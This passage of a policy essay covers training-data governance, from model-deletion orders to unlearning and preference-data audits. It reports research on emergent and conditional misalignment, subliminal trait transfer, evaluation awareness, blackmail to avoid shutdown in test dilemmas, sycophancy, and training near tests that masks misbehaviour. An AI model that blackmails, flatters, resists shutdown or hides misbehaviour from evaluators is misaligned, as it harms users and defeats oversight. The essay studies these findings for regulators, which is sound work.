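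*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION's smaller predecessor, argues that closing datasets after an audit is often a step backwards, and recommends a stricter licence instead. Outsiders can't examine the private collections that would replace an open one. This is a good reason to keep biased or offensive pictures available to researchers, but no licence could make abuse images lawful to share.

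### Face datasets that stayed in use

A retraction may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed 946 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people, or material derived from them. Two of the datasets were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, which contained video of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators had withdrawn both in April 2019 after criticism of how they collected the images.

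| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on two public sites | None found |
| Derived datasets containing original images | 5 available | 2 available |
| Trained models | Available in 20 code repositories | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Scaled up from the sample, these figures suggest about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year. The team regards its counts as lower bounds. Researchers used DukeMTMC more often, even though its original files had disappeared, because most worked with derived versions.

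The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC never clearly told people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not on the dataset's official page. When Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website, it also removed the official copy of the licence, which banned redistribution and commercial use. Of 21 repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 18 had released them under licences that allowed commercial use.

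*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. But the search relied on the dataset's name, so it would have missed projects that didn't mention their data. Peng and colleagues recommend clear retraction notices and checks by conferences before they accept papers. Those checks could discourage academics, but a company that never publishes wouldn't face them.

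### American model deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and required companies to destroy models. It first did so in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. According to Mintz (2024), the company had to delete any algorithms or equations derived even partly from that data. The company was already bankrupt, so the order mattered mostly as a precedent.

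The next case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos from closed accounts. The company also had 90 days to destroy numerical descriptions of the faces of users who had not consented, and any models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information.

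For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement under penalty of perjury. It also had to submit a sworn report after a year, which the FTC planned to publish, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The agency could demand records at ten days' notice. But a report by the company is weak evidence that no copy survives, and the order didn't require an independent expert to search the company's computers.

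In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) settled a case over its children's weight-loss app, Kurbo, which had collected data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms built from it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled in December 2023 over its use of face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in its stores. The FTC required it to delete the images and any resulting algorithms, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to identify and instruct those companies, HIPAA Journal reports. It was in bankruptcy when it settled and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*.

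The dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner in March 2026, without a fine. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) notes that some Democrats thought the settlement too weak. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified its deletion of the data on 7 April and said it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. Twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, the models had probably lost most of their commercial value.

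The FTC may now use the remedy less. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360, though he did not rule it out. In December 2025, the agency had also cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company. According to Hogan Lovells, that order had banned a tool for writing reviews, so it concerned a product rather than training data.

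### What deletion would cost at the frontier

These cases mostly involved specialised models that companies could do without or had already abandoned. A face-recognition model may also depend on one collection of photographs, which makes it reasonable to treat the model as a product of the unlawful data. But a general language model draws on millions of sources, and the words "in whole or in part", read literally, would require deleting it because of one unlawful blog post.

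If a frontier model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 50 times the EU's threshold, retraining it would cost about $700 million and occupy 100,000 chips for nearly five months. This assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, repeating Olmo 3's pre-training would cost about $1.6 million. These figures exclude staff, failed experiments and lost sales. A deletion order might also cover fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on the original's answers, and other companies own some of these models.

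LexBlog argues that large companies can absorb the loss of a few models and rebuild them in days or weeks. That was plausible for models from the Everalbum period, but it no longer holds for a company's main general-purpose model. The cost of replacing such a model also makes regulators less likely to order its deletion, especially if thousands of businesses and public services rely on it.

### Does unlawful training taint a model in Europe?

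In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy authorities, set out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), two risks must be insignificant: that somebody extracts data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, and they should check the developer's evidence instead of accepting its word.

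A developer might break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by scraping dating profiles and training a model on them. How that affects the model's later use depends on whether the model retains personal data and who runs it.

| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the developer runs it | Authorities decide case by case, and the breach can count against the developer when they weigh its interests against those of the people in the data |
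| The model retains personal data and a bank runs it | The bank should have checked whether the training was lawful, and can't ignore a court or authority that has found a breach |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation and the earlier breach shouldn't affect it |

The treatment of anonymous models lets the developer keep whatever the model learned from the profiles, such as how people write about themselves. This makes sense if the purpose of privacy law is to protect the people described, but it does little to discourage unlawful scraping. Authorities can still act on the original training, however. They can order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, which depends on the risks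 to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. A frontier developer could therefore use the $700 million cost of retraining as an argument against deletion. National law can also be stricter. Italy's privacy code, for example, bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

In May 2025, a Cologne appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Ireland's privacy regulator also let the company proceed that year, after it improved its notices and objection form. By contrast, South Korea's regulator ordered Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model for scoring the risk of failed payments, because the model used data about roughly 40 million Kakao Pay customers who had not agreed to the transfer.

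The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws, could make deletion rarer still. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the package's privacy provisions on 21 October. These provisions would let companies process personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". People would keep the right to object, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Training data could include sensitive information, such as health data, only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

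The Commission's original proposal, which Pinsent Masons quotes, similarly excuses a company from removing sensitive data if this would mean re-engineering the model. Under either version, the company could filter the model's outputs instead of retraining it. The filter would have to keep working for as long as anyone used the model, and it would offer no protection if the weights leaked.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. KIberblick reads the text differently, because the legal basis it refers to already requires companies to balance their interests against those rights. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states kept the existing definition of personal data. The anonymity test should therefore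 survive, but a company that bought training data with coded identities might escape the GDPR if it couldn't work out who the people were. The Council's text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

### Removing data without destroying the model

The simplest alternative is to leave the unlawful records out of the next training run. This costs little, and developers replace their models often. But the current model stays in use, and the developer must keep a permanent list of excluded material, since a new crawl could collect the same pages. The next model could also be trained on the old model's answers.

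Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from an existing model. One exact method requires the developer to split the data in advance into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions. Deleting one record then means retraining only the model that used it, which is about 5% of the work of retraining them all. Large language models work much better as one model trained on everything, so their developers rely on approximate methods, which adjust the finished parameters to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text.

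Approximate unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. This rose to 83% when the team stored the parameters with less precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Further training can also bring knowledge back, as it did with the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues reviewed.

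A company that keeps its weights private can control how people use the model, so imperfect unlearning combined with an output filter may be enough to stop the model revealing someone's address. These measures are inadequate for an open-weight model, where the company lacks that control. They also can't undo the general benefit of training on a million pirated novels, because nobody can identify which part of the model's fluency came from them.

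### Which remedies deter

A developer has good reason to take unlawful data now if it expects only to have to remove the data later. In a hypothetical case, using an unlawful dataset saves a developer $20 million in licence fees, and the developer has a 20% chance of getting caught.

| Remedy | Cost if imposed | Chance of the remedy once caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the next run | $1 million | 100% | $0.2 million |
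| Late payment of the licence fee | $20 million | 90% | $3.6 million |
| Fine | $150 million | 90% | $27 million |
| Deletion of the model | $700 million | 2% | $2.8 million |

Only the fine costs the developer more than it saved. Deletion would also deter the developer if regulators ordered it in more than about one in seven of the cases they caught, but it costs so much that they are unlikely to order it that often. For a small company with a $1 million model, the threat of deletion is more credible, and an order could end the business. Late payment doesn't deter the developer because it pays only the ordinary price, and only if caught. The *Bartz* settlement avoided this problem by requiring Anthropic to pay far more than the price of a book. Anthropic also had to destroy its pirated copies, but none of its models.

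For frontier developers, a large fine combined with an order to exclude the data from future models seems a better general deterrent than deletion. Deletion remains appropriate when a model's main function depends on the unlawful data, or when the model reveals dangerous or intimate information that nobody can reliably suppress. A temporary ban on using the model could also pressure a company without destroying anything, and the EDPB lists temporary limits on processing among authorities' powers.

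### Copies abroad and in public

Foreign companies can be hard to punish. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photographs for its face-recognition service. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in France, then added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it complied. An authority can do little more if a company has no local staff or assets.

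Regulators can reach a foreign developer's local customers more easily than the developer itself. Under the EDPB's opinion, a European bank that runs a foreign model containing personal data has to check how the developer obtained that data, so the developer could lose European business after a finding against it. Tracing every affected model is harder, because AI has no equivalent of the approval applications that let European authorities suspend medicines over bad studies.

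For datasets that anyone can download, enforcement is best aimed at the sites that host them. An authority could give hosting services the hashes of a withdrawn dataset's files so they could block new uploads. Exact hashes are easy to evade, so the services would also need fingerprints of individual items, like those used on LAION-5B. They could then find derived versions, such as the ones that kept DukeMTMC in use, but not copies that people exchange privately.

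## Fine-tuning and preference data: dataset checks compared with model evaluations

Regulators can rarely recall a dataset once people have copied it, so they have good reason to check it before anyone trains on it. Fine-tuning and preference data are the best candidates for this. A small team can read a useful share of 200,000 preference pairs, and developers collect those pairs specifically to change how a model behaves. If reading this data carefully doesn't reveal how the model will behave, reading a sample of web pages won't either.

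### Two audits of Anthropic's preference data

Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022. Crowdworkers, paid to do small online tasks, talked to a model and compared pairs of answers. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice and chose the more helpful answer. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer, which became the rejected one. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied data.

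Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, after developers had used it to train more than 200 models. They read 400 conversations from the harmless part to work out categories, then labelled a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred conversations.

| Preferred answer in the harmless part | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
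| Unhelpful: the model talks nonsense, misunderstands or repeats the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model answers the harmful request or insults a minority | 43.7% |

The margin of error from sampling is only about 1.5 percentage points. A larger source of uncertainty is that only one auditor labelled each conversation, and other people might have labelled some of them differently.

The harmful answers may have been labelled correctly, since a crowdworker who saw two harmful answers could only pick the less harmful one. Preference training on that pair still pushes the model towards less harmful answers. But the auditors' training procedure, which they took from earlier work, began with fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which teaches a model to imitate the harmful ones among them. This data would probably fail China's labelling standard, which requires preferred answers to be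 free of risky content.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined which human values the same dataset expresses. The team drew up seven categories of values from journals of philosophy and related fields, and five researchers labelled 6,501 records. In a trial on 200 records, the five agreed closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Information seeking accounted for 37% of the labelled records and knowledge for 31%, while justice and the rights of people and animals came last at 3%. The team then trained a classifier to label the whole dataset and two others. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of Anthropic's data, 0.17% of a set of answers written by GPT-4, and 0.04% of WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset.

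These categories mostly describe what a conversation is about. A question about where to get a flu vaccine counts as information seeking whether the answer is good or bad. In Anthropic's data, the categories appeared at almost the same rates in the preferred and rejected answers, with knowledge at 33.8% and 33.7% and justice at 1.76% in both. Preference training depends on the difference between the two answers, so these rates are little help in predicting what a model would learn from the data. The smallest figures are also unreliable. In WebGPT Comparisons, 0.04% is about eight records, and a human check of 500 results found that the classifier was wrong 16% of the time.

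The audit is more useful for finding gaps. A company building a medical chatbot could learn that its data has few examples about patients' rights and commission more. But the preferences in the dataset reflect the views of the crowdworkers, and the value labels reflect the judgment of five researchers from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, so neither shows what a wider public would choose.

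### Audits since 2025

More recent audits compare the preferred answer with the rejected one directly. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits people rewarded in three preference datasets and found that they favoured longer answers in all three. Politeness had a strength of 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, but only 0.01 in ratings from a public arena where visitors compare chatbots. The arena ratings also barely rewarded less harmful answers. This is useful to a regulator because a developer that trained mainly on arena ratings would have to make its model safe by some other means.

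People's preferences can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how often the same person gave two similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. The median rater did so for more than half of similar pairs in PRISM and for roughly a third in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because similar prompts are not identical.

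Estimates of outright error vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of unreliable labels in Anthropic's dataset at 39%. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports a search of the training part of the same dataset for labels that contradict those of similar records, which confirmed 3,873 flawed records, or about 2.4%. The second method finds only contradictions, so it will miss consistent errors. A law that capped labelling errors at, say, 5% would have no clear meaning until someone specified how to count them.

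Automated audits can cover every record, but their results depend partly on the models used to do the audit. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used one model to label each record's topic, difficulty and safety, and a second to score whether the preferred answer was better. The second model was trained on other preference datasets, so the result partly measures agreement with those. A regulator could get stronger evidence by having new people relabel a random sample and reporting how often they agreed with the original labels.

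### Do flaws in the data reach the model?

Chehbouni and colleagues tested whether the problems they had read about would appear in trained models. They had noticed that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, which is full of attempts to provoke abuse, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. They suspected that a model would learn to treat some identity words as signs of danger.

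They took three older models that had not had extensive safety training and trained one version of each on the full dataset and another on a copy that left out conversations whose prompts mentioned any of 50 identity terms. The table shows the share of requests each version refused.

| Model | Harmful requests, full data | Harmful requests, filtered data | Harmless requests, full data | Harmless requests, filtered data |
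|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 61% | 49% | 34% | 23% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 39% | 16% | 17% |
| OPT 2.7B | 63% | 59% | 26% | 21% |

Versions trained on only the helpful part refused almost nothing, so the harmless part did make models refuse harmful requests. It also made them refuse harmless requests at uneven rates. GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that contained the word "older". These figures include confused replies, because the test treated phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. Confused replies became common after training, as would be expected when 44.5% of the preferred answers in the data were unhelpful.

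Reading the data therefore predicted the kind of fault quite well, but it did not predict how large the fault would be or that removing the identity terms would help two models and leave Pythia about the same.

Some flaws in training data don't carry over to the model. When *First-Order In-Context Shapley* tracked a 9-billion-parameter model through training on Anthropic's data, the model didn't learn the labels of the flawed records. It ended up favouring the answers those labels marked as worse, presumably because the many correct records outweighed the few wrong ones. An inspector who found the flawed records would have been wrong to expect the model to learn their errors.

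### Insecure code and hostile answers

Flawed fine-tuning data can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

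The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they produced interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even 6% is a striking change, given that the data contained no hostile remarks.

Betley's team used two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either control did not become hostile in general. The team's explanation was that insecure code written for an innocent purpose does not imply bad intent, so a model trained on it is less likely to generalise to other bad behaviour.

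An inspector who scanned only the answers for security flaws would have rated the harmful dataset and the second control the same. An inspector who also read the requests could have told them apart, but few people would have guessed that training on the harmful dataset would produce a model that talked about enslaving humans.

Some of the same researchers have since found that the second control was less safe than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the usual questions in wording that resembled the training data. They presented each question as class material to the models trained on code with a teaching purpose. They also trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and told those models to format their answers as Python code.

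| Fine-tuning data | Model | Hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions | With wording like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

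The same file had very different effects on two models from one company. The mixed data also shows how a model can pass a standard test after training on data that is almost entirely bad. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes. After this training, GPT-4o gave no bad answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

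Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the original effect in 12 open models from four families. They trained each model twice, with different random settings, and used 240 new prompts. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The length of training also mattered. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps but showed no measurable misalignment until later. Stopping early may not always remove the problem, though, because one early-stopped model responded much like the fully trained version to prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour.

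### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found an effect that, unlike the flaw in the insecure-code experiments, can't be detected by reading the training data. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes their method. A "teacher" model, here GPT-4.1 instructed to love owls, writes lists of numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a "student" model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal or tree, the student gave the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

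Cloud's team called this "subliminal learning". It also happened when the teacher wrote computer code, and it passed on more serious traits. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations.

Cloud's team found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject moves its parameters toward the other's.

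Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base. They used small models whose pre-training is public, including sets that differ only in their starting parameters or in the order of their data. They counted a transfer when a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than every student in the control group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs met this test, and the probability in those runs typically rose by 35 percentage points. When starting parameters and data order both differed, 19% of runs met it, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Transfer between different models is therefore usually weak, although the probability rose by 61 points in one of these runs.

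Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in one small model when they updated all the parameters. Nobody has yet shown how complex a trait can pass this way.

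Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn in the same proportions, which kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models but only 5% to 36% in another. An inspector could therefore notice that a file has unusual number frequencies, but would have no way to tell that those frequencies meant "owl".

The effect also appears in a form of training where the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. The researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal, and the preference still passed to the student. Because the student wrote the text, an inspector could read all of it and find nothing that came from the teacher.

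These experiments show that a dataset's effect depends on which model is trained on it, how long the developer trains, and the situation in which people later use the model. The contents of a fine-tuning dataset therefore can't justify certifying it as "safe" for every model. Provenance records are more informative. If a developer records which model generated each item, as China's standard already requires for fine-tuning data, an inspector can find out whether that model misbehaved and whether the model being fine-tuned has the same base model.

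### What evaluations miss

Model evaluations avoid these problems because they measure the finished model, but they cover only the situations that testers think of. Dubiński and colleagues asked eight questions 100 times each. If a model gave no bad answer in 800 attempts, its true rate for those questions could still be as high as 0.37%, at 95% confidence, or 37,000 bad answers in 10 million similar conversations. The test sets no limit on the rate for questions unlike the eight, as the fishing trip illustrates. In the GPT-4o experiments, finding the misbehaviour required a clue from the training data, which an evaluator who never sees the data wouldn't have.

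A model may also behave differently in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. But recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from this year in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested.

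Test questions can also get into the training data. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a leading programming test, because of growing contamination, and recommended a replacement (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken, and warned that such flaws can distort the safety case for a model.

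Developers can find copied test questions by searching their data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for items from 208 tests. The program looked for runs of eight matching tokens and then checked how far each match continued. The highest rate was 0.026% of documents, in the fine-tuning data for reasoning. Even this low rate would mean 585 documents in a set of 2.25 million examples, the size of Olmo 3's, which is enough to hold every question of a 500-question test.

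The search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on reworded copies raises a model's score even on other questions from the same test, but not on related tests. Examining the model is unlikely to expose these copies, because memorisation tests usually look for exact strings. Finding them requires searching the data by meaning, which only the developer can do for most commercial models.

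### Training close to the test

A developer can spoil a test without training on any of its questions. Anthropic used tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma, such as one where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in an average of 22% of cases across three of these tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of fine-tuning data to reduce this rate.

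| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the assistant also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind, more of it | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations where a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

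Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on the test, but Anthropic also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas close to the test did not improve the results of such audits, while the model trained on the advice conversations had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

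An outsider could not have known from the test scores alone which result to trust, but an inspector with the training data could have worked it out by noticing that thousands of training scenarios had the same structure as the test. A search for copied text would have found nothing, so the inspector would have had to compare the training scenarios with those in the test or ask the developer whether it wrote them with the test in mind. Regulators could also keep some tests secret.

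The same experiments show why reading the data isn't enough. In the first two sets of dilemmas, the assistant behaved well in every conversation the researchers kept, yet training on one set cut misbehaviour to 15% and training on the other cut it to 3%. For the advice data, a final step in which a model rewrote each answer lowered the rate from 19% to 1%. A reader might have preferred the richer answers, but nobody could have worked out these rates without training the models.

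Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, and most of the experiments used two sizes of model. The company says its evaluations can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they don't cover.

### Questions that only one check can answer

If two developers fine-tune the same model in exactly the same way on identical stories, one using licensed copies and the other pirated copies, the resulting models have identical weights. Model evaluations therefore cannot show whether the authors consented or whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

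The same dataset can also have different effects on different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved differently after being fine-tuned on the same file of insecure code, so examining the file alone could not have correctly predicted the behavior of both.

| Question | Dataset check | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Did people consent to this use of their data? | Yes, if the consent records are complete | No |
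| Did the developer obtain the data lawfully? | Often, with contracts and purchase records, though a court may have to decide | No |
| Did the developer respect people's privacy? | It can show what personal data the developer held and on what terms | It can prove that a model leaks someone's details, but not that the developer was entitled to hold them |
| Can the model help with something dangerous? | No, though missing material makes it less likely | It can prove that the ability exists, and gives weaker evidence that it doesn't |
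| How will the model behave in use? | No, though it can suggest what to test | For situations like those in the test |

Filtering can keep specialised knowledge out of a model, but users can supply it later, so a regulator that is concerned about a dangerous ability has to test the model for it.

### When the two checks agree or disagree

A regulator that ran both checks would face four possible combinations of results.

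If the data and the model both pass, the developer should be free to release the model, but someone still has to monitor it after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update after users complained that the model had begun to flatter them. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's evaluations before release had missed the flattery, and tests with a small group of users had gone well. A check for unlawful or harmful content would probably have passed the ratings too, since a thumbs-up is innocuous. The sensible requirements here are monitoring after release, a channel for complaints and a previous version to go back to.

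The misaligned teacher's number lists are an example of clean data producing a bad model. The regulator should act against the model and shouldn't excuse the developer because the data was certified. Banning the lists would achieve little, because they are harmless to read and usually have a much weaker effect on unrelated models. It would be more useful to find out which model generated them, then identify and test the other models trained on its output.

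When a dataset fails its check but the model passes its evaluation, the regulator's response should depend on why the dataset failed. If the developer had no right to the data, good test results are no defence. The remedy should be a fine or payment and removal of the files, as with Anthropic's pirated library, and the model can usually stay in use. If the problem is the content, evaluators should test the model again. The auditor can describe the suspicious records to them so that they can write prompts that resemble those records. Dubiński and colleagues used this kind of prompt to raise the rate of bad answers from under 0.4% to 25% in a model that had looked safe. If the model also passes the new tests, the regulator should normally allow it, because some bad records have no effect.

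The case for intervention is strongest when the dataset and the model both fail their checks. The harmless part of Anthropic's old dataset had poor answers and an uneven mix of identity words, and GPT-2 trained on it refused harmless questions about some groups far more than others. The developer should keep such a model off the market, correct the data and train again from a version of the model that has never seen the faulty data. Training the existing model further on good data is less reliable. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code, 10,000 helpful conversations reduced its rate of bad answers to ordinary questions to about 0.1%, but the rate was still 0.41% when the prompt asked for Python formatting. The developer should also evaluate the retrained model, because Pythia refused as many harmless requests as before when the identity terms were removed from the data.
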